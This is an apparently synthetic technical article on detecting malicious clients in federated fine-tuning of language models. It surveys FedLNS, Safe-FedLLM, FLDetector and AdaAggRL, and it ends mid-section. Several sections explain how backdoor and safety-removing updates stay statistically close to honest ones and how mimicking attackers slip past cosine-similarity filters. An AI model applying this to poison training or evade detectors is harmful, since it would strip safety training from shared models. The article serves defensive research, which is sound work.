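# Multi-view anomaly detection for flagging malicious clients in federated LLM training

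## Federated training and the client that imitates honest ones

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that never leave their owners. Hospitals, firms or phone users each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the changed parameters, which a coordinating server merges into a new shared version. The method suits cases where privacy, ownership or regulation prevents collecting the data in one place. Researchers now apply it to large language models, mostly for fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to follow instructions or handle a specialist field.

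A malicious participant, or client, can return parameters that damage the shared model. The server never sees the clients' data, so it has to judge each client by what it returns. The usual approach is anomaly detection, in which the server measures every contribution and flags the outliers. This works badly if the server measures only one quantity and a malicious client's contribution looks ordinary on it. Multi-view detection tries to address this by measuring each client in several ways and judging the results together.

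### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds a shared model with parameters wₜ, draws some of the clients and sends each a copy. Client i trains its copy for a few steps on its own texts and returns a model with parameters wᵢ. The difference Δᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ is the client's update. The server then merges the updates by a weighted average:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ pᵢ Δᵢ, where pᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ

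Here nᵢ is the number of training examples behind client i's update, and the sums run over the clients in that round. The weights add up to one, so averaging the returned models directly with the same weights gives the same result. Researchers call this rule FedAvg, for federated averaging. Clients with more data have more influence on the result. In *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), each client reports its own example count along with its model, so the server relies on unverified weights as well as unverified models.

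Sending billions of parameters between clients and server takes a lot of bandwidth, so federated fine-tuning commonly uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. The model then computes with W + BA, where BA is scaled by a constant. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, and together they hold 65,536 numbers. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama3.1-8B, with each client training 3.41 million LoRA parameters, roughly 0.04 per cent of the model. Each client sends the server the change in these small matrices.

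The server receives the change but none of what produced it. Li and colleagues list the training texts, the targets (the words the model should learn to predict) and the optimisation procedure as things the server cannot directly verify. This is deliberate, because a server that inspected the texts would take away the privacy that clients chose federated training to protect.

### What a malicious client may want

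Some attackers want only to make the model worse. Li and colleagues study clients that train towards wrong words, which raises the shared model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies this general damage as an availability violation and notes that it usually shows up in standard performance metrics. The server's operator can therefore expect to notice the damage, but only after the server has merged the update, and the drop in performance does not identify the client that caused it.

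A backdoor is harder to notice because the attacker wants the model to work normally unless an input contains a chosen trigger. NIST counts this as an integrity violation, because the harm falls on a small set of inputs. Ordinary test questions will not contain the trigger, so they will not reveal the backdoor. According to *FedDetox* (2026), a paper on safety training for small language models across many devices, backdoor updates also stay statistically close to honest ones, so detectors that look for outliers miss them.

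The third aim, specific to models trained to refuse dangerous requests, is to undo that training. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, describe an attacker who wants the shared model to comply with harmful requests while still answering normal ones as before. They also explain why the resulting updates blend in with honest ones. In an image classifier, a client that trains with false labels contradicts the honest clients, because it teaches "dog" for images they label "cat". But a client that trains a language model to answer harmful requests teaches it to respond directly and in detail, and honest clients teach it much the same thing with ordinary questions.

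A client can send harmful updates without intending to. *FedDetox* is mainly about "unaware" clients, whose data contain toxic text without their knowledge. A detector that flags such a client has found a harmful update but not an attacker, so the operator may want to respond differently than to an attack.

### How undefended training fares

Tao and colleagues measured what happens to safety training when the server merges everything it receives. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, the server drew three clients at random, each client trained for ten steps, and the server averaged the results. Honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, and malicious clients trained on harmful material.

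Tao and colleagues gave the trained model the harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and used a program to compare its answers with fixed text patterns. Their main score, Rule, is the percentage of answers that pass as safe. Pattern matching is repeatable and takes little compute, but it ignores meaning, so an answer can pass or fail on its wording alone. The researchers therefore added MD-Judge, a language model that classifies each pair of request and answer as safe or unsafe. They measured helpfulness with MT-1, the score for first answers in a standard test of conversation.

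On one pair of honest and harmful datasets, the Rule score for Llama3.1-8B fell from 90.77 with no malicious clients to 60.77 when two in ten clients were malicious. The table gives the full series for that pair, along with the Qwen2.5-7B results from Tao and colleagues' appendix.

| Malicious clients in ten | Llama3.1-8B, Rule | Llama3.1-8B, MD-Judge | Llama3.1-8B, MT-1 | Qwen2.5-7B, Rule | Qwen2.5-7B, MT-1 |
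|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.77 | 75.77 | 2.72 | 97.69 | 5.14 |
| 2 | 60.77 | 20.77 | 3.18 | 77.69 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 51.73 | 14.81 | 3.18 | 60.77 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 43.27 | 7.31 | 3.28 | 55.00 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 45.77 | 7.69 | 3.34 | 39.04 | 5.17 |

MD-Judge classified fewer answers as safe than pattern matching did. With two malicious clients, it classified only about a fifth of Llama's answers as safe. Helpfulness did not fall, and on Llama it rose slightly, so an operator who monitored only the quality of ordinary answers would have seen nothing wrong.

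On the other three data pairs, two malicious clients in ten lower Llama's Rule score by 30 to 32 points and Qwen's by 20 to 38 points. The attackers had little access to training. If the server draws three of the ten clients each round, 47 per cent of rounds contain no malicious client, yet the honest updates in those rounds did not repair the damage.

Earlier results from Ye and colleagues, on the older Llama2-7B, also show this effect. One malicious client in ten lowered the Rule score on one data pair from 79.04 to 54.81. The effect also held in a larger federation, where 30 malicious clients out of 100 lowered the score from 79.23 to 37.31. All of these results come from simulations in which each client has an equal share of the data, and real federations will be less uniform. More importantly, the malicious clients in both studies ran the ordinary training procedure on harmful data and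 made no effort to disguise the result.

### Why honest variation gives an imitator room

A detector needs a reference for what a normal update looks like, and it often takes this from the other clients in the round. One common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The server can compute each update's similarity to the average direction and flag clients whose similarity is below a threshold.

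Real clients hold different data, so their honest updates lie further apart and the detector needs a looser threshold than it would if their data were similar. One client may have legal contracts, another clinic notes, and a third chat logs in two languages, and each pulls the model towards its own material. Such data is called non-IID because the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. Suppose honest clients in some federation range from 0.3 to 0.9 in their similarity to the average. A threshold of 0.5 would flag some of them every round. A threshold of 0.25 would flag none of them, but it would also miss any malicious client that stays above 0.25. Greater differences among honest clients require a lower threshold, which lets a malicious client deviate further from the average without being flagged.

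Model size adds to this. Fixing an update's length and its angle to one reference direction removes only two of its 3.41 million degrees of freedom, so very different updates can share the same length and angle. Li and colleagues argue that, in existing defences, honest variation across so many dimensions can obscure a malicious deviation. An attacker does not need a large deviation if the server repeatedly merges a small one.

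A mimicking attacker deliberately keeps its updates close to honest ones on the measurements it expects the server to make. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that such updates passed a cosine-similarity filter throughout twenty rounds of training. The experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, and six clients, two of them malicious. Few experiments have tested this kind of attack on language models. *FedLNS*, for example, explicitly excludes attackers who shape their updates to mimic honest ones on the quantity the detector measures, and suggests them for future work.

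A malicious client's updates can also resemble honest ones when the client isn't trying to imitate them. Ye and colleagues compared the updates of ten clients after 100 rounds, with two clients for each of five datasets, two of which were harmful. The malicious clients did not form a separate group in the pairwise cosine similarities. Tao and colleagues, who constructed their data the same way, compared the B matrices in the model's first layer and found that honest and malicious updates differed enough to build a detector on. The two studies used different models and different mixes of clients, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that whether a malicious client can be detected depends on what is measured.

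### Views and multi-view detectors

A view is one kind of measurement of a client, such as the length of its update, the update's direction, how the update spreads over the model's layers, the client's consistency from round to round, or the returned model's behaviour on a few test inputs. A multi-view detector scores each client on several views and makes one decision from all of them.

A detector that computes many numbers may still have only one view of each client. *FedLNS* records how each client has changed the parameters of every normalisation layer (a component that rescales the signals passing through the model). This yields a long list of numbers per client, but they all come from one kind of measurement. Two measurements with different names can also be identical. The length of an update is by definition the distance between the returned model and the shared model, so a detector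 gains nothing by using both.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "multi-view" often refers to several sources of data about the same object, such as a patient's scans and the doctor's notes. A federated model may train on both, but this gives the server no second measurement of the client. Training several models doesn't give the server several views of a client either. Li and colleagues describe an earlier defence, FLCert, which divides the clients into groups, trains a separate shared model for each group and combines the models' predictions. This limits how much a malicious client can affect the final prediction, but it does not score any client.

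### What the server must have

All of this assumes that the server can inspect each update separately. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so a detector on the server cannot measure clients individually.

Views that draw on a client's past also need stable identities. If a client can leave and return under a new name, its record starts over. If one party can enrol under many names, known as a Sybil attack, a few attackers can appear to be many separate clients. Li and colleagues assume fixed client identifiers and exclude both cases.

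Most detectors also assume an honest majority, because they treat the typical client as normal. Once malicious clients outnumber honest ones, the median update may be malicious, and the honest clients become the outliers. A detector with an external reference, such as labelled examples of harmful updates or a trusted dataset on the server, depends less on an honest majority.

Honest clients can be a majority of the federation and still be outnumbered in a single round. If three of ten clients are malicious and each round draws three at random, malicious clients form the majority in 18 per cent of rounds. *FedLNS* reduces this risk by comparing clients with the latest stored measurements of every client seen so far, including those absent from the current round. It assumes that fewer than half of all clients are malicious.

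## Measuring the parameters of an update

The server can compute every view in this section from the updates alone, without running the model. Most of these views need a reference point for the round. A single extreme update can shift the plain average a long way, so detectors often use the coordinate-wise median instead. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' changes and takes the middle one. The result, labeled m in the table below, has one value per parameter, like an update, but usually doesn't match any client's actual update.

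### Seven views and what each one misses

In the table, Δᵢ[r] is client i's change to parameter r, and Δᵢ,ℓ is the part of its update for layer ℓ. The norm ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of x, and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. The cosine cos(x, y) is x·y / (‖x‖₂‖y‖₂), where x·y is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of x and y.

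| View | Formula | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | ‖Δᵢ‖₂ | Unusually large or small updates | Direction |
| Euclidean distance to the centre | ‖Δᵢ − m‖₂ | A large deviation of any kind | Where the deviation lies |
| Manhattan distance to the centre | ‖Δᵢ − m‖₁ | Small deviations in very many parameters | A large deviation in a few parameters |
| Cosine similarity to the centre | cos(Δᵢ, m) | An unusual direction | Length |
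| Sign agreement | Share of r where Δᵢ[r] and m[r] have the same sign | Disagreement across many parameters | The size of every change |
| Layer share | ‖Δᵢ,ℓ‖₂ / ‖Δᵢ‖₂ | Change concentrated in a few layers | A change that scales all layers equally |
| Similarity between clients | cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) | Groups that send near-copies | A malicious client acting alone |

The length of an update can expose a client that enlarges its update to outweigh the others, but it also varies for harmless reasons, such as a client training for more steps. It helps little when a malicious client trains normally on bad data. Li and colleagues tested a merging rule that shortens long updates before averaging them. With 40 per cent malicious clients, their GPT-style model ended with a perplexity of 2,684 under this rule, against 1,591 with plain averaging. Even without malicious clients, the rule raised perplexity from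 1,243 to 1,809, so shortening the updates was probably holding back honest training.

Euclidean and Manhattan distances add up deviations differently. Suppose one client deviates from the centre by 1 in a single parameter, and another deviates by 0.001 in each of a million parameters. Both have a Euclidean distance of 1, but their Manhattan distances are 1 and 1,000. A server that computes both distances can therefore tell a concentrated deviation from a diffuse one.

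Adding Euclidean distance to length and cosine similarity gains nothing, however, because the three are linked:

‖Δᵢ − m‖₂² = ‖Δᵢ‖₂² + ‖m‖₂² − 2 ‖Δᵢ‖₂ ‖m‖₂ cos(Δᵢ, m)

All clients in the round share the same m, so the server can use the other two numbers to calculate the distance. A detector that uses all three therefore has only two independent measurements.

Cosine similarity gives most weight to the parameters that changed most, so an update can score highly by matching the centre on a few large changes, even if its other parameters agree with the centre no better than chance. Sign agreement would show this, since it counts every parameter equally. But parameters that barely moved have nearly random signs, and counting them equally moves honest clients' scores towards one half, the expected score for two unrelated updates.

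Measuring an update layer by layer helps detect deviations confined to a small part of the model. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of layers with the same structure. If an update has equal length in each of 32 layers, doubling the part in one layer raises the total length by only 4.6 per cent. That rise is easily mistaken for honest variation, but the layer's own length has doubled. The server can also compute distance, cosine similarity and sign agreement for each layer. This produces many more numbers per client, so in most rounds some honest client will look unusual on one of them.

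The last view in the table compares clients with one another, so it needs no centre. If one party controls several clients and submits nearly the same update through each, those clients will be more alike than honest ones. Honest clients with similar data also resemble one another, so high similarity is only a reason to look closer. The evidence from language models is weak. Tao and colleagues tested FoolsGold, a merging rule that gives less weight to clients whose updates are too alike. On Llama3.1-8B with three malicious clients in ten, it changed the Rule safety score by about two points or less in either direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the score by 9 to 12 points on three pairs of datasets and lowered it by 3 on the fourth.

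### Why distances over a whole model blur small deviations

A distance adds up deviations from every parameter, including the harmless ones. Suppose honest updates scatter around the centre with independent, normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ in each of D parameters. An honest client's squared Euclidean distance is then Dσ² on average, and it varies between clients with a standard deviation of σ²√(2D). Now suppose a malicious client deviates by a further 3σ in 1,000 of the parameters. This adds about 9,000σ² to its squared distance, however large the model is. The honest variation grows with D:

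| Parameters in the distance | Honest variation (one standard deviation) | Malicious addition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 affected ones | 45σ² | 201 |
| 3.41 million (a LoRA update) | 2,612σ² | 3.4 |
| 8 billion (a full model) | 126,491σ² | 0.07 |

The same deviation is obvious in the first row but undetectable in the last. Detection is harder in real federations, because unusual text shifts many parameters together and the noise is not independent. In the LoRA case, a 1 per cent difference between honest clients' squared distances is 34,100σ², nearly four times what the malicious client adds.

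Measuring fewer parameters can keep an attack's effect from being blurred, provided the attack affects the parameters measured. Li and colleagues describe an earlier defence, Dim-Krum, that compares clients only on the parameters with the strongest signs of a backdoor. *FedLNS* and *Safe-FedLLM* choose parameters in advance, based on the model's structure, so each depends on the attack leaving a trace in the part of the model it measures.

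### LoRA factors and their product

A LoRA client returns two matrices, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, in place of the shared A and B, but the model uses only their product. Leaving out LoRA's scaling constant, and writing ΔA and ΔB for the changes in the two factors, the client changes the weight matrix by:

ΔWᵢ = BᵢAᵢ − BA = ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA

The lengths of ΔA and ΔB do not determine this result, because the terms can reinforce or cancel one another. Checking the factors separately can therefore flag honest clients and miss malicious ones. If an honest client's B doubles and its A halves, both factors look unusual although the model has not changed. Missing a malicious client is more serious, because many federated LoRA systems check and merge the factors separately, and *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that factors that look normal on their own can have a harmful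 product.

The server should also measure the factors A and B. When it averages them separately, the shared model receives the product of the averages. With two clients of equal weight, that product is ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂). The two middle terms combine one client's B with the other client's A, and neither client's product contains them.

Computing views on the product is cheaper than it looks. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, so does BA, but its length needs only small matrices:

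‖BA‖₂² = trace[(BᵀB)(AAᵀ)]

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and at rank 8 both BᵀB and AAᵀ are 8 by 8. The change BᵢAᵢ − BA is the product of a matrix with 16 columns and one with 16 rows, so the same method works with 16-by-16 matrices. A similar formula gives the cosine similarities between clients. Manhattan distance, sign agreement and the coordinate-wise median depend on individual entries, so the server has to build the products to compute them, but it can do this one weight matrix at a time.

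### FedLNS: normalisation layers as a signature

*FedLNS* measures only the normalisation layers, which have a trainable scaling factor and, in some architectures, a trainable offset for each signal they rescale. These layers are small and occur throughout the model, so the server can measure changes at every depth. In a model 256 signals wide, like the ones Li and colleagues trained, a standard normalisation layer has 512 parameters. A client's signature is the list of changes to all the normalisation layers' parameters. The server extracts it from the returned model, so clients send nothing extra.

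The server keeps the latest signature of every client in a history bank. It updates the bank before it screens the round, so the bank also contains signatures from clients the server then rejects. Screening begins once the bank covers a set number of clients, by default 100 out of 200. With 20 random clients per round, this takes about seven rounds.

The server next puts all the parameters on a common scale. For each parameter r it takes the median m[r] of the stored changes, and then the median distance from that median, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, d[r]. Client i's signature sᵢ becomes:

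zᵢ[r] = (sᵢ[r] − m[r]) / d[r]

Suppose five clients changed a parameter by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 thousandths. The median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the last client scores 38. With the mean and standard deviation, the same client would score only 2, because its own value inflates both. The client's overall deviation score is the median of the absolute zᵢ[r] over all parameters, so it rises only when a large share of the signature is unusual.

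The server could flag clients above some fixed score, but someone would have to choose that score. *FedLNS* instead fits two statistical models to the zᵢ of the current round. One treats the clients as a single bell-shaped cloud and the other treats them as a mixture of two. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) then decides between them:

BIC(c) = −2 log L_c + p_c log N, with p_c = (c − 1) + 2cD

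Here c is the number of groups, L_c is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, N is the number of clients in the round and D is the number of parameters in the signature. Each group needs a mean and a variance for every parameter, and the second term penalizes the model for these values. The server chooses the model with the lower BIC. If that model has one group, the server keeps every client. If it has two, the server keeps the group with the lower typical deviation score and excludes the other from the merge.

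This choice does not depend on which group is larger, so it can still be right in a round where malicious clients outnumber honest ones. If 80 of 200 clients are malicious and each round draws 20 at random, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about one round in nine.

#### Results

Li and colleagues trained three small language models from scratch, one each in the style of GPT, BERT and LLaMA. They repeated each run of 200 clients and 200 rounds with three random seeds. Malicious clients trained on real text with every target word replaced by a random one. The table compares the perplexity under their merging rule with that under the best of six others when 40 per cent of clients are malicious.

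| Model | Data | FedLNS | Best other rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | IID | 1,281.63 | 1,449.72 | 11.59% |
| BERT-style | IID | 697.62 | 725.76 | 3.88% |
| LLaMA-style | IID | 217.14 | 228.52 | 4.98% |
| GPT-style | Non-IID | 1,286.50 | 1,579.81 | 18.57% |
| BERT-style | Non-IID | 658.21 | 731.73 | 10.05% |
| LLaMA-style | Non-IID | 220.18 | 233.42 | 5.67% |

*FedLNS* came first in all six cases, even though Multi-Krum and Trimmed Mean were given the true share of malicious clients as a setting. On the GPT-style model with IID data, perplexity under *FedLNS* rose by 2.8 per cent as the malicious share went from zero to 40 per cent, compared with 28 per cent under plain averaging. The BERT-style result on non-IID data is less certain than it looks in the table, because the standard deviation across the three *FedLNS* runs was 92 points, which is larger than the 74-point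 gap to the next rule.

These results may not carry over well to fine-tuning a large model. A perplexity of 1,282 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 1,282 equally likely ones, so these models had learned little. In the non-IID runs, each client received two stretches of the same body of text, so clients differed in topic or style but hardly in language or task. Ordinary LoRA tuning also leaves the normalisation layers frozen, so all clients would return identical normalisation parameters, and *FedLNS* would have nothing to measure unless the operator trained those layers too.

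The tests also suggest that *FedLNS* often discards honest clients. Li and colleagues compared it with a version that skips the BIC and always splits the clients into two groups. With no malicious clients and IID data, both versions gave the same perplexity to two decimal places on all three models. The merged models would have differed if the BIC had kept every client in those rounds, so *FedLNS* probably split the clients in nearly all of them. The harm was small in these tests, with a perplexity of 1,247 on the GPT-style model against 1,243 for plain averaging. It could be larger in a federation where the clients with unusual data are the only source of a language or a speciality.

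A fuller bank gave better results early in training. With 40 per cent malicious clients and IID data, waiting for 150 clients instead of starting immediately lowered the LLaMA-style model's perplexity in the first ten active rounds by 75 per cent. Waiting also lowered the same model's perplexity from 2,274 to 623 on non-IID data with no malicious clients, so better detection cannot fully explain the improvement.

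All of these results apply to crude sabotage. Li and colleagues excluded attackers who imitate the signature. The attackers they tested should be easy to separate from honest clients, because their training contradicted honest training on every word.

### Safe-FedLLM: a trained probe on the first layer

*Safe-FedLLM* has the more relevant test setting, since its clients use LoRA to tune existing models of seven and eight billion parameters, and the malicious clients train the model to give harmful answers. Its detector measures only the B matrices in the model's first layer. The parameter count that Tao and colleagues give for Llama matches LoRA on two weight matrices in each of 32 layers. If they used that setup, the detector measures 40,960 of the 3.41 million LoRA parameters, or 1.2 per cent.

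The server joins the changes in these B matrices into one long list x and divides it by its length, giving x̃. A logistic regression, which Tao and colleagues call a probe, then turns x̃ into a probability that the update is malicious:

s = σ(a·x̃ + c), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The list a and the number c are learned from labelled examples, and the probe classifies an update as malicious when s is at least 0.8. Because x̃ has length 1, a·x̃ equals ‖a‖₂ cos(a, x). The probe therefore uses cosine similarity too, but it compares the update with a learned malicious direction instead of the centre of the round. This comparison does not require an honest majority, but it cannot detect differences in update length.

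Tao and colleagues built three detectors on the probe. They differ in which updates they feed to it:

- **Step level.** The probe classifies the client's LoRA change after each of its ten local training steps. The client's score is the share of steps classified as honest, with older rounds counting for less.
- **Client level.** The probe scores only the finished update, and the server averages the results over the rounds in which the client took part.
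- **Shadow level.** Each client trains a second set of LoRA matrices purely for inspection. These never enter the shared model, and the probe classifies their changes step by step.

Each detector lowers the weight of suspicious clients in the average. The step level requires the state of the LoRA matrices during local training, which clients in an ordinary federation do not send. The shadow level also assumes that a client trains its shadow matrices on the same data as its real ones, which the server cannot check directly.

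#### Results with three malicious clients in ten

The table gives the Rule score, where higher is safer. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours. FLAME groups the updates, discards the smaller group, limits the length of the rest and adds noise. The harmful data came from BeaverTails or MaliciousGen, and the honest conversations came from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat.

| Method | Llama, BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat | Llama, BeaverTails and WildChat | Llama, MaliciousGen and LMSYS-Chat | Llama, MaliciousGen and WildChat | Qwen, BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat |
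|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no malicious clients | 90.77 | 84.81 | 90.58 | 82.31 | 97.69 |
| Plain averaging | 51.73 | 49.42 | 52.88 | 48.08 | 60.77 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 | 45.96 | 61.73 | 46.15 | 72.88 |
| FLAME | 52.50 | 43.46 | 48.85 | 35.77 | 77.88 |
| Step level | 88.85 | 80.58 | 90.96 | 81.35 | 70.38 |
| Client level | 84.42 | 82.12 | 91.15 | 80.00 | 69.04 |
| Shadow level | 91.92 | 79.42 | 92.50 | 79.62 | 97.88 |

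On Llama, all three detectors restored most of the safety that the malicious clients had removed. Multi-Krum and FLAME recovered little, and on the WildChat pairs they did worse than plain averaging. However, the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because each round had only three clients. The theoretical guarantee for Krum, the rule that Multi-Krum extends, requires more than 2f + 2 clients in a round with f malicious ones, so it doesn't cover a three-client round with even one malicious client.

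With Qwen, the step and client levels scored below both Multi-Krum and FLAME in the last column, where only the shadow level restored safety. On the other three pairs, the step and client levels beat both rules. The probe's advantage over general-purpose rules evidently depends on the model and the data, even when the attackers don't try to hide.

Tao and colleagues also counted correct and incorrect flags on Llama. With three malicious clients in ten, the client level and the shadow level both flagged every malicious update. The client level also flagged between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent of honest updates, depending on the data, while the shadow level flagged none. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 updates, 40 of them honest, which 20 rounds of three clients would give. If that is the sample, 2.5 per cent is one honest update, and a detector with no false flags in 40 honest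 updates could still have an actual false positive rate of about 7 per cent.

#### What the probe depends on

Precision, the share of flagged updates that are malicious, fell steadily over the rounds at the step and client levels. Tao and colleagues attribute this to drift, in which new updates look less and less like the ones the probe learned from as the learning rate falls and the shared model changes. They therefore freeze each client's score after round 20 of 100, so later behaviour does not affect it. The shadow matrices are separate from the shared model and keep a constant learning rate, so they avoid most of the drift.

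The probe also needs labelled examples of attacks before training starts. Tao and colleagues produced them by simulating a federation in which half the clients were malicious and keeping the updates from the first ten rounds. They removed the samples used in the main experiments, but the simulation still drew on the same collections of honest and harmful text. The results therefore give little evidence of how the probe would handle a kind of harmful data that nobody had labelled.

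The probe also depends on the federation starting from the same random LoRA values as the probe's training run. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so by the product formula, the first change to the weights is mostly ΔB·A. With a different random A, the same change to the model requires a different ΔB, which probably no longer matches the direction the probe learned. Tao and colleagues fixed the starting values in their tests and acknowledge that this may be hard to guarantee in practice. They also warn that a probe trained for one base model may work poorly on another, so changing the model can require collecting labelled updates and retraining the probe.

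Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an attacker who knows about the probe and adapts to it. Tao and colleagues also compare the three levels as alternatives and never combine them. Combining them would still give the server only one kind of measurement, because all three apply the same probe to first-layer B matrices.

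## Measuring a client's history and a model's behaviour

The parameters of a single update show how a client changed the model, but not whether that change is typical of the client or how the changed model behaves. The server has to keep a client's earlier updates to tell whether a new one is unusual. To measure the model's behaviour, it has to run the returned model on test inputs, or compare the update with one it produced by training on data it trusts.

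### Predicting a client's next update

In *FLDetector* (2022), the server predicts each client's next update and looks for clients whose actual updates keep missing the prediction. An honest client trains on the same data every time, so its update should change mainly because the shared model has moved since the last round. The prediction adds this expected change to the client's previous update:

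Δ̂ᵢ,ₜ = Δᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Hₜ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

The matrix Hₜ estimates how updates change when the shared model changes. For the 3.41 million LoRA parameters of Llama3.1-8B, it would have more than 11 trillion entries, so the server never builds it. The server instead uses L-BFGS, a standard method, to estimate the product Hₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) from a short record of recent changes.

Suppose a client raised one parameter by 4 thousandths last round, and the estimate implies that this round's increase will be 1 thousandth smaller. The server expects an increase of 3 thousandths. An increase of 3.1 thousandths would be consistent with the client's past, but a decrease of 2 thousandths would not. *FLDetector* measures this prediction error over the whole update, averages it over ten rounds and starts detection at round 50. It assumes that every client takes part in every round, and it was tested on image classifiers.

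The estimate of Hₜ becomes unreliable when clients hold different data. *FLDetector* uses the same matrix for all clients, although a client with legal contracts may react to a change in the shared model differently from one with chat logs. *FedRecover* (2022) predicts updates to repair a model after an attack, and found that a single matrix for all clients could leave the repaired model close to random guessing. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested detection directly, which might tolerate larger errors because repair chains many predictions together. It still found *FLDetector* inaccurate in many cases, which it attributes to non-IID data. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) keeps the prediction method but estimates a separate matrix for each client. This should suit non-IID data better, but it needs a longer record of every client.

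Even a perfect prediction would only catch clients that behave inconsistently. Tao and colleagues simulated malicious clients that ran ordinary training on the same harmful texts throughout, so their updates may well have been as predictable from their past updates as those of honest clients.

### Checking whether the inferred data stay the same

AdaAggRL looks for inconsistency in a client's data instead of its updates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, infer roughly what each client trained on and check whether it stays the same. The server starts with 16 blank images and adjusts them for 30 steps, until training on them would push the model in nearly the same direction as the client's update did. An image network then converts the results into lists of features. The distance d between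 two sets of features is their maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. AdaAggRL converts it into a similarity:

S = 2 cos(tanh(d / 2)) − 1

S is 1 for identical distributions and falls towards 0.08 as they move apart. The server computes it for three pairs:

- the client's current data and its own previous data
- the client's current data and the average over all clients in the round
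- the client's previous data and that average

A fourth number measures how well the reconstructed images reproduce the direction of the update, since a poor reconstruction makes the other three unreliable. A program trained by reinforcement learning sets the weight of each number.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaAggRL on four image datasets, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. One of their four attacks mimics normal clients. Under that attack, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ended with 75.31 per cent accuracy when defended by AdaAggRL and 9 per cent when defended by either Krum or the coordinate-wise median. AdaAggRL's accuracy under the other three attacks was between 74.5 and 75.8 per cent, so mimicry gave the attacker almost no advantage over them.

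In one experiment, Wang and colleagues removed both comparisons with the average, leaving only the comparison with a client's own past, and the defence became weaker. They explain that a malicious client's inferred data can differ from normal data in a stable way, so the client looks consistent with its own past. A history view therefore also needs a reference outside the client's own record.

There is much less evidence from language. In an appendix to the paper's 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues trained a small text classifier on film reviews and compared inferred word representations instead of images. Malicious clients were generally less similar to their own past than honest clients were to theirs. This result supports the idea behind the view, but the experiment did not test the defence, and the classifier was far smaller than a language model. The method also treats the update as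 a single gradient, the direction that one training step follows. A client that fine-tunes for ten steps returns the sum of ten different steps, which should make its data harder to infer.

### How rare participation starves a history view

A federation with thousands of clients may draw only a small fraction in each round. If a client takes part with probability 0.05, the server can expect to see it once in twenty rounds. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, describe the number of appearances K with a binomial distribution. For T rounds and participation probability q, the chance of fewer than m appearances is:

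P(K < m) = Σ (T choose k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m − 1

The table applies the formula to twenty rounds.

| Chance of taking part in a round | Expected appearances | Chance of fewer than 2 | Chance of fewer than 5 | Chance of fewer than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 74% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 7% | 63% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 0.6% | 41% |

A client must take part in at least two rounds before it can be compared with its own past. In the first row, about three quarters of clients take part in fewer than two. Filling a ten-round window like *FLDetector*'s would take about 200 rounds, but Tao and colleagues trained for only 100.

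Two appearances may still be too few to separate a malicious client from noise. Behfar and Mortier consider a test that measures each update along the direction of the attack. If malicious updates are shifted by an amount μ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the number of appearances needed is:

K ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / μ²

The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the operator accepts. For a 5 per cent false positive rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.8. Detecting a shift as large as the noise then takes eight appearances, or about 160 rounds at a participation probability of 0.05. Detecting a shift half as large takes 32 appearances, or about 640 rounds. These figures are optimistic, because a real server does not know the attack's direction in advance.

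Filling in missing rounds does not solve the problem. For their experiments, Behfar and Mortier adapted Flanders, a detector that treats clients' updates as a time series. It required an entry for every client in every round, so they filled missing rounds with the client's most recent update. A client seen only once then has a constant record, whether it is honest or malicious. *FedLNS*'s history bank avoids most of this difficulty because it stores one signature per client and compares clients with one another.

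### Loss on a probe set

A behavioural view can work on a client's first appearance, because it needs only the returned model. The server keeps a probe set of M short texts and measures how well each model predicts them. For a language model, the usual measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token (a word or part of a word):

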